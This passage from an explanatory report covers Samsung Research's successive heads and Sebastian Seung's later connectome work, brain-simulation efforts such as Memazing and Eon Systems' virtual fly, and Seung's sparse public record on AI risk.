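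Samsung made the commitment as a company, almost a year and a half after Seung stopped running its research, so it is little evidence of his views on AI risk. Safety had already come up at Samsung during Seung's 2022 forum, where Johannes Gehrke of Microsoft gave a talk on using very large models responsibly and fairly.

Yoshua Bengio gave the strongest warning, on the first day of the 2025 forum, which the chip division hosted. He described the risk that AI models could escape human control or that people could misuse them. He proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would aim to give truthful answers instead of imitating or pleasing people. Samsung Research's programme the next day included a keynote on reducing the harms of generative AI. Subbarao Kambhampati, who had appeared at Seung's 2020 forum, also spoke that day, about the models' weaknesses in factual accuracy, planning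 and complex reasoning. Cheun's published remarks were about AI's usefulness to customers.

### Janghyun Yoon

On 21 November 2025 Samsung named Janghyun Yoon (Yoon Jang-hyun) to both of Cheun's posts, head of Samsung Research and chief technology officer of the DX Division. Samsung (2025) said it wanted to strengthen its "technology leadership". It also said it wanted to secure a foothold in future technologies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Establishes Jun Younghyun and Roh Taemoon Dual CEO System*.

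Yoon, a software engineer born in 1968, has spent most of his career at Samsung. He has a doctorate in electronic engineering from the Georgia Institute of Technology. He joined the company's phone business in 2003 and later led teams working on connected devices and Tizen, Samsung's operating system. In 2024 he took charge of software for Samsung's mobile products. That November he became chief executive of Samsung Venture Investment, the group's venture capital company, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Jang-hyun Appointed as New CEO of Samsung Venture Investment*. The English version of that article credits his first two degrees to the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology, which must be a mistake because the institute admitted its first students in 2009, six years after he joined Samsung.

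His year in venture capital may have mattered for his new job. The market research firm TrendForce noted that he had overseen investments in AI, robotics and biotechnology, so he had at least seen what start-ups in those fields were doing.

In the same month, Lee Yoon-soo, who had introduced a platform for personalized data across Galaxy products, became head of data intelligence at Samsung Research. Samsung said the promotions showed its commitment to leadership in "AI, robotics and semiconductors", according to Asia News Network's *Samsung taps new AI talent in biggest reshuffle in years*.

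Yoon's priorities are harder to find than his employer's. The best evidence is a keynote he gave on 18 September 2026 to about 80 outside developers and Samsung executives in Mountain View, California. According to *Samsung outlines AI, robotics vision at Silicon Valley forum* (Jo, 2026), he discussed new products that could come from combining AI with robotics. At the same event, Roh Tae-moon, the co-chief executive who runs the DX Division, called AI "an unstoppable force".

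For the same purpose, Samsung that month recruited Juan Carlos Niebles, an AI researcher at Stanford, to lead its North America AI Center. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung hires Stanford AI scholar to lead its AI development in North America*, described this as a shift towards physical AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world, as a robot does. The shift was partly a return to the robotics of Seung's time.

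However, Yoon shares responsibility for robotics. In July 2026 Samsung gathered its robotics work into a new Robotics eXperience office, which is responsible for strategy and core technology and reports directly to the chief executive (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics launches CEO-led robotics unit to drive future growth*). Roh heads the office himself. Yoon may well influence what it builds, but Roh probably makes Samsung's most important decisions about robots.

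### The reshuffles of November 2026

Yoon almost certainly still heads Samsung Research. Samsung announced six changes among its presidents on 20 November 2026, and the official list, *삼성전자 사장단 인사* (2026), does not include him or anyone taking over his posts. It names Lee Jong-myung as a new chief technology officer, but in the chip division.

Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026) noted in *삼성전자, 전영현·박학규·노태문 유임* that Yoon was the only executive promoted to president in the previous year's regular reshuffle. All three new presidents in 2026 came from the chip business, probably because of its profits. Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics names new heads of memory, mobile businesses* that chips accounted for 106.5 trillion won of Samsung's record third-quarter operating profit of 107.44 trillion won. Everything else, including the phones, televisions and appliances that Samsung Research works on,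 contributed less than 1%.

The same reshuffle removed Roh from the day-to-day running of the phone business so that he could concentrate on new businesses such as robotics. This could bring him closer to Yoon's work or reduce Yoon's share of it.

A second round, on 24 November, covered 131 promotions at vice president level and below, so it would not have included a new president for Samsung's research arm. In *'HBM4 주역' 전면에…반도체가 승진자 절반 넘었다*, Kim Si-so (김시소, 2026) counted 61 promotions in the DX Division, down from 92 the year before.

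### Three kinds of research head

| Head | Background | Other posts while head | Stated priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seung, June 2020 – December 2022 | Physicist and neuroscientist; professor | Princeton professor | Vision, language, robotics, health, on-device AI; brain-inspired learning |
| Cheun, December 2022 – November 2025 | Communications engineer; professor, then head of Samsung's network business | Chief technology officer, DX Division | AI agents and practical benefits for users |
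| Yoon, since November 2025 | Software engineer; Samsung manager, then venture investor | Chief technology officer, DX Division | Products that combine AI and robotics |

Each head has had a longer career inside Samsung's businesses than the one before. Seung came from a university. Cheun had also been a professor but had since managed a business that sold equipment to phone companies. Yoon had worked for Samsung for more than two decades. Both successors were also formally responsible for the whole division's technology, so they had more reason than Seung to talk about products and were not as free to talk about theories of the brain.

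Samsung was still willing to put professors in charge of research. On the day it appointed Yoon, it also chose Hongkun Park, a Harvard chemist and physicist, to run SAIT, its longer-range laboratory. Park took over from Jun Young-hyun, the head of the chip division. SAIT would probably have suited a scientist with Seung's interests better than Samsung Research did.

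## Digital brains and Seung's later views on AI, 2023 to 2026

Seung's biggest scientific result since he stepped down as head of Samsung Research is the FlyWire connectome, a wiring map of the whole brain of one adult female fruit fly. *Nature* published it in October 2024. The map contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another. The worm's map had 302 neurons, and a map of a fly larva's brain, published in 2023, had about 3,000.

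Seung led the project with his Princeton colleague Mala Murthy. Researchers at Janelia had already sliced and photographed the brain. Seung's laboratory supplied the neural networks that traced the neurons through the images, and scientists and volunteers corrected the tracing online, much as EyeWire's players had. Sven Dorkenwald, the main paper's first author, did the work in Seung's laboratory and joined MIT in January 2026, according to the McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2025).

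A second map followed in April 2025, covering about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and half a billion connections. Researchers first recorded the mouse's neurons while it watched clips of motocross, BASE jumping and luge. The Allen Institute then cut the tissue into roughly 28,000 layers, and Seung's team traced the neurons (Princeton University, 2025). People had checked much of the tracing, but not all of it, when the map came out. The mouse map covers only a small piece of a brain, but unlike the fly map, it includes both the wiring and the activity of the same cells, so researchers can check predictions based on the wiring against the recorded activity.

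Seung's lab has since announced, in *Welcome to the Connectomic Era*, that it had shut down its image analysis work, begun in 2007, and was "passing the baton" to a company called Zetta AI. The lab now concentrates on working out what brain maps mean.

### Predicting what a neuron does

Seung gave his own demonstration in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, a single-author paper in the same 2024 issue of *Nature*. He argued that scientists will soon know far more about the structure of many nervous systems than about their activity, so they should learn to start from the structure.

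One of his predictions is that three types of cell in the fly's visual system, called Dm3 cells, detect the orientation of edges and bars, an early step in recognizing shapes. Each facet of the fly's eye receives light from one small patch of the world and feeds its own column of neurons, so neighbouring columns respond to neighbouring patches. Seung based this prediction on his finding that a Dm3 cell collects its input from columns that lie roughly along a line, and that the line runs in a different direction for each type.

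For example, a cell might take input from five columns in a row and fire only when at least three are active. A bar lying along the row activates all five, so the cell fires, but a bar lying across the row activates only one, so it doesn't.

An experimenter could test this by showing a fly bars at many angles while recording from one type of Dm3 cell. The response should peak when the bar lines up with the cell's inputs and drop as the bar turns away. If the cells respond equally at every angle, Seung's prediction is wrong. Each of the three types should also prefer a different angle, which makes a match by chance less likely.

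The laboratory's website now calls this a circuit that the lab has "discovered". The paper more cautiously presented its function as a hypothesis to test with recordings. The images show the connections, but a wiring diagram alone cannot show that a fly uses them to see shapes.

### Turning a map into a simulation

A simulation goes further than this kind of reasoning by calculating what all the neurons do together. The simplest method, called the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats each neuron as a leaky bucket. Signals from other neurons fill the bucket while it constantly leaks, and when the level reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the bucket empties.

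The map supplies the strength and sign of each connection. If neuron A makes 20 synapses onto neuron B, the model gives that connection twice the strength of one with 10. The sign depends on the neurotransmitter, the chemical that A releases. In the fly, acetylcholine usually excites the receiving neuron, while GABA and glutamate usually inhibit it. Software can guess the transmitter from the appearance of the synapses in the microscope images.

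Take an invented circuit of three neurons. A sugar sensor makes 8 excitatory synapses onto a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and a bitter sensor makes 5 inhibitory ones onto the same neuron. At each step the motor neuron keeps half its previous level and adds whatever arrives:

new level = old level / 2 + 8 (if sugar fires) − 5 (if bitter fires)

It fires at 10 and goes back to zero. Here are its levels when the sensors fire at every step, with a star where the motor neuron fires:

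```
step                 1      2      3      4
sugar only           8     12*     8     12*
sugar and bitter     3      4.5    5.25   5.6
```

With sugar alone, the fly keeps trying to eat. With both sugar and bitter, the level rises towards 6 but never reaches 10, so the fly refuses the bitter food. The refusal comes from the synapse counts and signs, not from a rule that someone programmed.

Philip Shiu and colleagues did this for the whole fly brain in a 2024 *Nature* paper, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in the model and checked which other neurons became active. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste in real flies and that flies need to start feeding. The team also used it to predict which neurons in the feeding region would make a motor neuron fire, then activated such neurons with light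 in living flies and watched what the flies did. Other tests covered mixtures of tastes, as in the example above, and the circuit flies use to groom their antennae.

These are good results for such a crude model. But experimenters had studied feeding and grooming closely, and both involve fairly short paths from a sensor to a muscle. The model brain also stayed silent until it was stimulated, while many real neurons are active all the time.

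### Memazing

Seung now wants to build digital brains commercially. The technology journalist Ashlee Vance reported on 17 December 2025 that Seung had founded a company called Memazing (*Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain*, 2025). The company aims to reverse engineer how animal brains work by basing its software on maps of them, according to the description of a podcast Vance released the same day, Core Memory's *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (2025).

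In the description, Vance writes that the work could lead to AI that uses less energy, help with "aligning AI systems with human intelligence", and be a step towards emulating human brains and perhaps uploading minds. Seung talked with him for about an hour and a half and may have said something similar, but the description does not attribute any of these claims to Seung.

In 2012, Seung was scornful of people who worked on brain simulation. The fly map and Shiu's model are the obvious reasons for his change of mind, since neither existed then. Memazing seems to have made no news in 2026, so for now one can judge only the idea behind it.

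The energy argument is based on the fact that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a data centre. But a brain saves energy partly because of what it is made of. A copy of its wiring on ordinary chips would not have that advantage, and might easily use more energy than the animal. To save energy, Memazing would have to find a principle in the wiring that engineers could use in other systems, or run its simulated brains on special hardware.

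The weakest of the three arguments is the one about alignment, that an AI built like a human brain might share human motives or at least be easier for people to understand. Memazing is starting from animals, and a faithful copy of a fly would have a fly's goals. Even a faithful copy of a person might not want what other people want.

### Eon's fly

Another company gave the uploading claim an early public test. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that employs Shiu, released a video of a virtual fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes the fly wandering around a sandpit in search of pieces of banana and sometimes stopping to groom itself, while dots in the shape of a fly brain flicker beside it. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours, according to Futurism. The company's chief executive,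 Michael Andregg (2026), went further and titled his account *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*.

Eon combined a brain model like Shiu's with a virtual body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Andregg listed only four components of the brain model: the connections, their strengths based on synapse counts, their signs (excitatory or inhibitory), and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. He claimed "91% behavior accuracy".

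The 91% figure probably does not measure the behaviour of the fly in the video. *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, on Eon Systems' website, attributes it to the 2024 *Nature* paper and describes it as a match with real flies' neural responses. Shiu's model had no body at the time. *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, from the news aggregator Briefly, gave a different figure, 95% accuracy in predicting motor behaviour.

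It is also unclear how much of the movement came from the brain. On its website, Eon promises "No hand-coded behaviors" and no machine learning. But according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, the brain model only sends general signals, such as to steer or groom, and separate lower-level controllers determine how the joints move. The virtual body was NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly that other researchers had built and that could already walk and groom. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* pointed out that one of those researchers' videos showed behaviour remarkably similar to Eon's with no connectome involved.

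Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, illustrated the problem. Her team connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination until the worm's brain could move the fly, as reported in The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. If the wiring of an animal without legs can move a fly's body convincingly, then a video of convincing movement is poor evidence that a simulation has captured the right animal. The result does not refute Eon's brain model, because Brunton's team used deep learning to make theirs work and Eon says it did not.

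Some of the criticism came from Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation. In *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, it complained that viral posts had bypassed scientific scrutiny, and asked for clear definitions and agreed measures of success. A better test would be to predict how real flies behave in situations that the modellers had not used, and to show that scrambling the wiring makes the predictions worse.

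### The same wiring, different behaviour

Eon acknowledged several gaps in its simulated fly, according to Mindplex. Each neuron is a single point, without the branches and varied ion channels that shape a real neuron's response. The fly cannot learn or remember, and its hormones never change, so it has no equivalent of hunger.

The three-neuron example shows why hunger matters. Suppose a chemical released in a hungry fly doubles the effect of every sugar synapse. Sugar now adds 16 at each step and bitter still subtracts 5, so the motor neuron receives 11 and fires every time. The fly that refused bitter food now eats it, although no synapse has appeared or vanished. This is a simple case of Marder's old objection to Seung.

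Learning is a separate problem because a connectome records the connections at the moment the animal died, but not the rules by which experience would have changed them. A copy without those rules might behave like the animal for a short time but never learn anything new. On a panel in Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories*, one speaker guessed that researchers would struggle to read any memories even from a whole mouse connectome. Seung's laboratory is working on this problem by reconstructing mouse memory circuits with his old mentor David Tank.

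Better images might fill some of the gaps. The fly images have a resolution of 4 × 4 × 40 nanometres, which is enough to trace neurons and detect chemical synapses. Seung's laboratory envisions imaging a whole fly brain at 4 × 4 × 4 or even 2 × 2 × 2 nanometres, which would show much more of the biology inside each cell. These resolutions would produce 10 and 80 times as much data, respectively. Even then, an image of a dead brain would not directly show how its neurons had fired.

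Those who think wiring can explain much about the brain reasonably reply that the missing details may matter less than critics expect. In a 2026 article in *Daedalus*, Viren Jain, a former member of Seung's laboratory, and the Harvard neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman call the connectome "the foundational blueprint of brain function". Andregg similarly concluded from his fly that the architecture alone captures a great deal of information.

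The best evidence for this view comes from research on vision, not from Eon. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system with its wiring taken from a connectome. They did not know the properties of the individual neurons and synapses, so they estimated them by training the model to detect motion. Its predictions matched real recordings across dozens of experiments. The wiring accounted for much of this success, but the researchers also had to guess what the circuit was for, which is easier for a motion detector than for most of a brain.

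Seung was already having this argument in 2012, when he debated the usefulness of connectomes with the neuroscientist J. Anthony Movshon at Columbia University, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. Research on the fly has since given him much better evidence, at least for reflexes and early vision, but it has not yet shown that wiring is enough for anything resembling a mind.

### From a fly to a person

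Size is the other obstacle. The laboratory estimates that a mouse brain is 1,000 times larger than a fly's, and that a human brain is 1,000 times larger than a mouse's.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of the cost of mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, correcting a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Correction accounts for almost all of the cost, so the total depends mainly on how much of the correction AI can do. Seung's laboratory has handed this job to Zetta AI.

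Schons also worked on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which treats recording the activity of neurons, mapping their wiring and building the computer model as separate problems. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others. For example, the map of the fly's wiring is nearly complete, but recordings of its whole brain are far less complete.

Some researchers are still optimistic. The Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that human brain emulation "might happen in our lifetime". The first forecast seems plausible if "brain function" means a good range of measured behaviour. The second requires costs to fall enormously and the problems of chemistry and learning to be solved.

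As a possible alternative to a wiring map, a Stanford project plans to train a digital twin of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful.

### Seung on AI risk

Seung seems to have said very little in public about AI risk, language models or superintelligence since 2023. His conversation with Vance is the most likely place to find such views, because its description mentions alignment and uploading.

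In early December 2025, Seung spoke first at a salon in a Stanford professor's home on "synthesizing consciousness through neuroscience", according to the part of Vance's article reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain*. The guests, who included AI researchers, philosophers and a former monk, wanted to discuss how anyone might recognize a digital consciousness. Seung's participation suggests that he takes the question seriously, but it doesn't show whether he thinks a simulated brain would be conscious.

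Open letters add little evidence about Seung's views on AI. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* calls for making it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Its website features roughly 50 signatories, including Seung's Princeton colleague Jaime Fernández Fisac but not Seung. The featured names are only a selection, so Seung's absence is very weak evidence about his opinion.

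It also does not establish whether he signed either of two more demanding appeals from the Future of Life Institute. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has 31,810 signatures, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's October 2025 statement, which has more than 134,000, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.
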